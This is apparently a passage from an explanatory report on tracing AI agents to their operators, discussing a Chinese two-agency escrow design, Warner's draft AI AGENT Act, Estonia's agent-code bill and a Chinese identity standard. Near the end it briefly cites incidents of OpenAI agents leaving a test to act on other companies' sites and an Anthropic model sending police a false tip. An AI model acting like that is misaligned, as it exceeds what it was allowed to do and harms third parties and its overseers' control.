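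The protection does not extend to the state. He and colleagues write that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies and that no technical control would block an improper request, leaving only legal and procedural obstacles. The reference number is an ordinary entry in two tables, so an official with copies of both could match every agent registered to an individual with its owner in one operation. He and colleagues concede that nothing technical prevents this bulk matching if the law allows it.

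Lin would not find out that she had been traced. The system does not notify a traced person, and neither agency could, because neither knows that anyone has connected the person to the agent. Only the authority that ordered the trace could tell her. If it never brings a case, she has no chance to challenge the trace.

An inspector would have trouble finding abuse too. The Center can log which agent's number it handed over and on what authority, and the ministry can log which number it resolved. To follow a trace from start to finish, the inspector would have to match the two logs, which would reveal the link that the split is supposed to hide. He et al. suggest creating an oversight body that could compare the logs under its own legal safeguards, but no such body exists. They also recommend publishing the total number of traces, which might reveal a sudden rise but not whether a particular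 trace was justified.

The Center can learn a lot about an operator even without a name. All of Lin's agents share the number 4821, so the Center can tell that the agent that writes to gym members and the one that books medical appointments belong to the same person. A single order to the ministry would link Lin's name to the whole profile. Giving each agent a separate number would stop the Center from connecting them, but would make it harder to trace or cut off several agents together.

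Besides tracing agents, the Center can cut them off. If it revokes Lin's credentials, services that require them will reject her agents at their next call, and nobody has to learn who she is. Revocation could take only minutes to stop an agent that is threatening people, but it could also silence a critic. The rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency, although the Center is technically able to act without one. According to He and colleagues, it remains unsettled which agencies are authorised and whether the person cut off can appeal.

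Sub-agents that use their parent's connector also share its private key, so a trace would lead to Lin without showing which of her agents sent the threat.

### When the traced person is a stand-in

Suppose instead that Lin is a student who has never worked in marketing, and that a fraudster paid her to go through the face check and register his agents. Every signature is genuine and both agencies answer correctly, but the trace ends with her instead of the fraudster.

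He and colleagues expect operators to register agents through stand-ins, because real-name registration has repeatedly produced black markets in verified accounts. Their design makes this cheaper in one respect, since the ministry checks a person only once and one stand-in can then register any number of agents. Checking every agent would raise the price of using a stand-in but also burden honest users.

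A fraudster who uses a stand-in still has to recruit a real person who may talk to the police, and he loses all the agents in that person's name if the Center revokes her credentials. Investigators can also follow the payment from the student back to him, but that is ordinary detective work, and the identity system provides only the starting point.

The student may bear most of the consequences, particularly if somebody threatened her instead of paying her. A face check can show that she was present but not that she was willing. The paper claims that nobody can frame an innocent person, but this is true only in the narrow sense that an outsider cannot forge a link between Lin and an agent. The guarantee does not cover someone who takes part under duress or whose device an attacker controls.

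### Three ways to hold a name

He and colleagues compare their system with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who can reveal the operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chooses | The operator | The state holds no special power to trace | A dishonest operator reveals nothing |
| The state holds the name | An authority that compels both agencies | Works without the operator's help, and companies learn nothing | Nothing technical stops a state that misuses it |
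| Cryptographic threshold | A minimum number of parties acting together | Fewer than that number cannot trace anyone | Hard to run nationally, and the state may choose the parties |

The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users keep their own credentials and decide which facts to show, such as their age but not their name. One objection is that this makes accountability voluntary, and that nobody can approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. A service could refuse any agent whose operator stays anonymous, but it would then learn the names of all its honest customers, which escrow is supposed to prevent.

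They also point out that the wallet's technology allows tracking that EU law forbids. The issuer of a credential may not track how people use it without their permission, but in the formats the wallet relies on, the issuer's signature is the same every time somebody shows the credential. An issuer that obtained a website's records could therefore recognise its signature and identify the user. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Chinese system, where law and procedure have to prevent what the technology permits.

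A threshold scheme encrypts the operator's name with a key that no single party has. To share a secret number *s* so that any two parties can recover it, one can pick a random number *a* and give party *i* the value

*f*(*i*) = *s* + *a* · *i*.

The first two parties can combine their values to get 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = *s*. A party with only one value learns nothing about *s*, because every possible *s* fits some choice of *a*. Practical schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, and they can require any number of parties. They can also let the parties decrypt one name without assembling the key.

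Someone who stole the databases behind a threshold scheme would get only encrypted names, whereas someone who copied both Chinese tables could read the names immediately. Bulk tracing would need enough parties to cooperate, and one honest party could prevent it if the scheme required them all. He and colleagues accept that a threshold scheme is better at preventing abuse. They did not use one because China's national identity service already returned a reference number in place of a name, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding that service. They add that the state would probably appoint all the parties anyway.

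They do claim one advantage for their own design, that orders to two agencies leave a visible record where cryptography might not. This is not very convincing, because the parties to a threshold scheme can also record each time they take part, and in either system only people the agencies allow can see the record.

The paper's choice among the three options depends on whom the operator has more reason to fear. It favours escrow if the greater threat is companies, and leaving the choice to the user if it is the state. Serious legal consequences can change the result, as can the quality of the courts. Where courts do not credibly restrain the authorities, the paper's recommendation is "do not deploy escrow here".

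A national system gives everyone the same arrangement, even though people can have different worries. A shopkeeper who runs a purchasing agent may worry mainly about platforms that exploit her data, while a journalist in the same city worries about the police.

He et al. decline to say whether China passes their test. They call this a legal question outside their expertise and say their evidence doesn't support either answer. Given who employs them, they were never likely to publish a finding that Chinese courts do not restrain the police. The paper therefore explains when its system would be acceptable but leaves out the judgement readers need to decide whether it would be acceptable in China.

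The test predicts that a country with strong courts will refuse to trace operators for a country with weak ones unless the request meets the first country's legal standards. He and his colleagues therefore expect the agent economy to split between these two groups of countries, with agents from one group unable to offer accountability that the other can enforce.

### Does only attribution carry legal force?

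The case for any of these arrangements rests partly on a legal claim. He and colleagues distinguish four ways to make agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them public reputations, preventing harmful acts, and tracing acts to a legal person. They argue that the first three are useful but that only tracing has legal force when an agent commits fraud, injures someone or breaks a contract. Even if Dana watched everything an anonymous agent did, there would be nobody to sue.

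This is right if she wants the wrongdoer to pay or to stand trial, but the law can also act without tracing a particular act to a particular person. English courts grant injunctions against "persons unknown", and a court could order a messaging service to close an account whose owner nobody has identified. Britain has a fund that compensates people injured by drivers whom the police never trace, even though cars have number plates. Lawmakers could also require companies to put safeguards on their agents and fine those that do not, before anyone has been hurt.

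A trace is also not sufficient for a legal remedy. Once Dana knows about Lin, she still has to show that Lin broke a legal duty and that the threats caused harm. If Lin is a stand-in with no money, Dana may win her case and collect nothing. The paper acknowledges that the person identified may not be the one responsible, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that attribution is enough for a legal remedy.

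A narrower version of the argument holds despite these objections. Some remedies require a named person, so a society that wants them needs some way to find that person. That does not mean the state has to record in advance who operates each agent. Investigators already use payment records, service accounts and providers' logs, and He and colleagues rely on conventional evidence for harm that bypasses their credentials. Escrow would have to add enough to these methods to justify a register of everybody's agents, and nobody can say how much it adds without figures from a working system.

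He and colleagues also argue that untraceable agents are not a real option, because no major country allows fully anonymous digital finance or contracts at scale. This argument is good for payments, where banks have to identify their customers, but weaker for speech. Many countries protect anonymous pamphlets and sources even though such speech can have legal consequences. The paper also cites the legacy of the EU's Data Retention Directive as an example of mandatory lawful access, but the EU's highest court struck down that directive in 2014 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

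### The case against exceptional access

Security researchers have long objected to *exceptional access*, their term for systems that give the authorities a special way in. After the Clipper Chip, a group of them set out the objection in a 1997 report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. Many of the same people returned to it in a second report in 2015, when governments again asked for guaranteed access to encrypted data. In that report, Abelson and fourteen colleagues, including Matthew Green, Susan Landau and Bruce Schneier, note that lawmakers had dropped the demands of the 1990s, and that the police then found more effective ways to obtain far larger amounts of data.

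Both reports were about access to data and communications. The Chinese system reveals a name, and the agents keep the private keys that decrypt their messages, so a breach of the two agencies would not expose anyone's conversations. He and colleagues still accept that the objection applies to them and answer it in three parts.

The first part is that a store of keys that opens everything will attract the most capable thieves, and a single theft can compromise everyone. He and his colleagues reply that they have no such store, because each agency's records are useless without the other's. This is a good answer against an outside thief, but "useless" goes too far, since the Center's half contains profiles of what each person's agents do, and behaviour can reveal a name. The answer also leaves out the connector. Every participating operator runs this same program next to their agent, and services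 use it to check credentials, sign and encrypt. A serious flaw in it could affect every agent in the system, even if nobody broke into either agency.

The second part is complexity, because exceptional access adds components to a system that is already hard to secure, and each may contain mistakes or interact badly with the rest. He and colleagues say their design partly avoids this problem because it separates two organisations instead of introducing a new cryptographic protocol. Their system still needs two apps, a connector, credentials, an address registry and a way to revoke all of it.

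The last part is precedent, which He and colleagues say their architecture does not answer at all. As with India's tracing rule, the worry is that the tracing power will spread from serious crimes to civil disputes and then to minor offences. They suggest independent oversight, published statistics and legal powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. All three depend on the state's willingness to limit its own tracing power.

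Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that if one government can demand access, others will too, and a company with users in many countries has to decide which governments to obey. This choice does not yet arise in China's system because the system works only under Chinese law. The choice would arise if foreign services began to require Chinese credentials from Chinese agents, or if another country copied the design and asked foreign operators to register.

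The reply doesn't address one of the 2015 objections, that exceptional access requires somebody to keep keys that good security practice would delete. Keys are normally deleted as soon as they have served their purpose, so that a later theft reveals nothing about the past. Escrow creates the same problem for identities, because somebody must keep the number that links Lin to her agent for as long as anyone might want to trace the agent.

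China's rules show how a requirement to identify people can grow. Fintech News Hong Kong reports that online services there, including messaging apps and forums, have had to collect users' official identities since 2017, while the newer national online ID is still optional. Linking an agent to a person is also voluntary, but He and colleagues observe that the pressure to do so will rise as more services refuse agents without a credential. They say they do not know whether a future law will make it compulsory.

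## Should agents have to be registered?

China's escrow system is voluntary, but a government could require people to register their agents. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) have already called for a national registry of large AI models. That registry would have been short, and it would not have helped Dana, because thousands of customers may share one model.

In 2026 the proposals turned to agents. The US senator Mark Warner drafted a law that would create a register of the companies and people who provide agents. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill for a register that would hold a code linked to a person. China published a national standard that gives codes to the agents themselves.

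### Warner's draft law

Senator Mark R. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. The draft is mainly about competition. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) argues that, without clear rules, the dominant platforms could shut out rival agents or steer people towards their own products.

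The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would give people the right to have an agent act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. In return, whoever "operates or offers" the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent uses the platform's interface for agents. A company whose shopping assistant has ten million customers would register once, and its customers would not have to register. But someone who runs an agent at home for their own use would count as a provider and have to register personally.

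The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the rules. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the agent to wait for the result, so a dishonest provider could apparently use the platforms for months before anybody checked.

The draft requires only providers to register, and it does not say what the register would contain or who could read it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects it to track designations, among other things. In the draft, a designation is a user's choice of an agent, so such a register would show the government who uses which agent.

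The June draft does not require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that they would have to. The draft directs the FTC to ensure that an agent's request on a user's behalf is verifiable, and the standards agency NIST to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status. A provider might satisfy both with a token proving that some customer authorised the request, without naming the customer. The FTC could still require more in its detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that NIST might draw on the IETF's ongoing work on signatures for web bots.

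Suppose Member Care contacts Dana through the official interface of a messaging service large enough for the law to cover. The marketing firm, or the vendor that rents it the agent, would then have an entry at the FTC. That would give the FTC someone to question, but Dana might get little else. Most of the agent's duties protect its own user, in this case the firm. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, a duty that might extend to a stranger, though the draft does not say so. It must record its actions, but it has to show the records only to the firm, which can order it to delete them. The draft also sets up a group of government agencies to work on the harm that agents do to businesses and the government, with no mention of private individuals like Dana.

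Platforms may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, but they do not have to. CyberScoop points out that the FTC can remove a provider from its list but cannot stop platforms from dealing with it. An agent that clicks through the ordinary website, as a person would, does not use the interface that triggers the duty to register.

Sen. Mark R. Warner's office announced on 21 July 2026 that he was introducing the bill (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*). The announcement did not include a bill number, and the proposal has not become law.

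### Estonia's agent code

Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would be the first country to give AI agents personal ID numbers. According to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), the aim was to let people have a bot act for them without giving it their entire digital identity. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026) describes a second aim, to let the government track decisions made by AI systems.

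The plan would originally have let both people and companies register as many agents as they liked. By October, it allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR, explains that a shared register would link each code to a person so the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

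The marketing firm could not register its agent under this version even if it wanted to. This is odd, because the plan's main advocate had been thinking about companies. In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) argued for a registration framework to close an "accountability gap". By October, Liina Vahtras was the economy minister in charge of the bill.

Officials and outside experts had 12 days to comment on the draft law, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), from the Russian-language Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, wrote 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not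 to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

Cybernetica's Arne Ansper told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to the national ID card or its mobile equivalents. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that is easier to break into than their own ID card, which would reduce overall security.

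A register of agents only matches codes to people. To use it as evidence, an investigator has to know that the agent behind the act was really the one with that code, and a code that anybody can copy does not prove this. If a thief took over a weakly protected agent, the police would use the register to trace the act to the agent's owner, and the match would look more convincing because it came from the state.

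Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. The reply corrects the impression the June announcement gave but does not answer Ansper's objection. A bank that wants to know whether it is dealing with a customer or the customer's agent still needs proof that the code is genuine.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November anyway. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the country's Public Information Act to let people register a code, which suggests that registration is optional. The government's stated goals are to distinguish a person's acts from their agent's and to ensure that the agent's acts are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые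 ведомости, 2026). The newspaper adds that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a publicity stunt. It is unclear how far the cabinet's version addresses Cybernetica's concerns.

### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026, China's market regulator published the country's first national standard on connecting AI agents, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". Its seven parts cover subjects including the overall architecture, how to create identity codes, and how agents use tools. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), the standard is meant to create a single framework for managing the identities of all AI agents.

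Much of the purpose is commercial. If agents from different companies identify themselves and connect in the same way, a business can combine ready-made components instead of building its own, which lowers costs and gets products to market sooner.

Cao does not say whether the codes are compulsory. Chinese national standards can be binding or only recommended, so a framework meant for "all" agents does not necessarily require anyone to comply. But even a voluntary standard could become hard to avoid if the largest platforms connected only to agents with a code.

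Cao also doesn't say who can match a code to an operator, which matters most for privacy. The standard is separate from the escrow system, which splits that knowledge between two agencies. If one body held all the codes and the operators' names, operators would have less protection than under escrow.

| | Warner's draft | Estonia's bill | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Companies that provide agents for large platforms, and people who run their own | Individuals, with one agent each at first | Not reported |
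| What the register holds | The provider's registration, with no list of contents | A code linked to a person | Identity codes for agents, other contents not reported |
| Who can look it up | Not specified, though platforms could check an agent's status | The authorities | Not reported |
| Is it compulsory? | Only for using a large platform's interface for agents | Apparently not | Not reported |
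| What happens to unregistered agents | Platforms may refuse them | No penalty reported | Not reported |
| Latest known status | Announced as a bill on 21 July | Cabinet approval on 12 November | Published on 26 June |

### Identifying agents without a public register

Some American proposals would identify agents without creating a register of everybody's agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, called for "a common identity system" covering agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate that would be the basis for deciding what each agent may do. Cossa said the government had no such system across its agencies and that his office planned to begin testing tools that autumn.

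Cossa was talking about the government's own systems. An intelligence agency can shut out any software it does not recognise, and its staff have no claim to use its network anonymously, so his remarks only weakly support requiring the public's agents to be registered.

MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reports that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose when they visit a website. Under such a rule, websites get this information directly, so the government does not have to keep a list of crawlers. But price-checking bots lose their anonymity, and operators can lie about a crawler's purpose.

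### What victims and users could gain

Arbel and colleagues write that when an AI causes harm, the first step is to identify which AI did it, because nobody can be held accountable until then. Registration could shorten the search. Dana has so far complained to a gym manager who knew nothing. If the messages had carried a registration number, she could have complained to the company that ran the agent, which might well have stopped it the same day.

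This works only if the victim receives the number. Warner's office wants agents to show websites and online services that they have valid authorisation, but the draft does not require them to show it to the people they write to. Estonia's register is for the authorities, so Dana would depend on officials, as she would under China's escrow system.

Registration can also benefit those who register. Under Warner's draft, a platform that turns an agent away on security grounds must give its reasons to the provider and the FTC and allow time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider can then appeal, and the FTC can overrule an arbitrary refusal. Today, a small developer blocked by a large platform may have no such remedy.

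Estonia's code could also help an agent's owner show that the agent placed a disastrous order, but it would not determine who has to pay for the order. Teige calls who authorised an action the harder question, and an owner who gave the agent vague instructions may still be responsible for the result.

### Speech, small developers and those who stay away

Civil-liberties groups appear to have said little about registers of agents, but their objections to similar measures partly apply. Like India's tracing rule, which Access Now opposed, a compulsory register would mostly cover people whom nobody has reason to investigate.

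The danger to anonymous speech depends on who has to register. Suppose a pseudonymous blogger uses a home-made agent to post on a large social network. Warner's draft would require the blogger to register with a federal agency for the agent to use the network's official interface, but not to post the same words by hand. If the blogger used a company's agent instead, only the company would have to register, although it would probably know who the blogger was. The draft gives people who value their anonymity a reason to post by hand or rely on a company. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, so a rule that made people register before an agent could publish for them might face a constitutional challenge.

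Besides registering, small developers would have to meet the duties of care, privacy and record-keeping in Warner's draft, which users cannot waive. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a fault in an agent with 200,000 users could count as 200,000 violations. A start-up might not survive the fine. Hobbyists who run agents only for themselves would face less risk, because each would normally have only one affected user.

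Certification could add to the imbalance. The FTC would presume that a certified provider complies with the main duties until somebody shows otherwise, although Biometric Update says this is not an absolute safe harbour. A company with a compliance department can get certified more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Self-declaration lets the volunteer register, but a fraudster can also register by making a false declaration.

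Fraudsters may not register, and a platform that wanted to exclude their agents would first have to tell those agents apart from human customers.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that a register would also miss operators who mean no harm. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a test, so OpenAI would have had no reason to register them for use on other companies' sites. Anthropic did not intend its model to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. Neither victim would have found the agent in a public register unless the law covered every agent a company ran, including those in its laboratories.

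A register is most useful for an operator like the marketing firm, which deliberately sends its agent to contact the public and does not hide. Warner's draft would cover such firms only on the largest platforms. Estonia will begin with individuals. If parliament passes the bill, the trial will show whether people want a code and whether the register is secure, but companies will not be in the register, so the trial will not show whether someone in Dana's position can find the company behind an agent.
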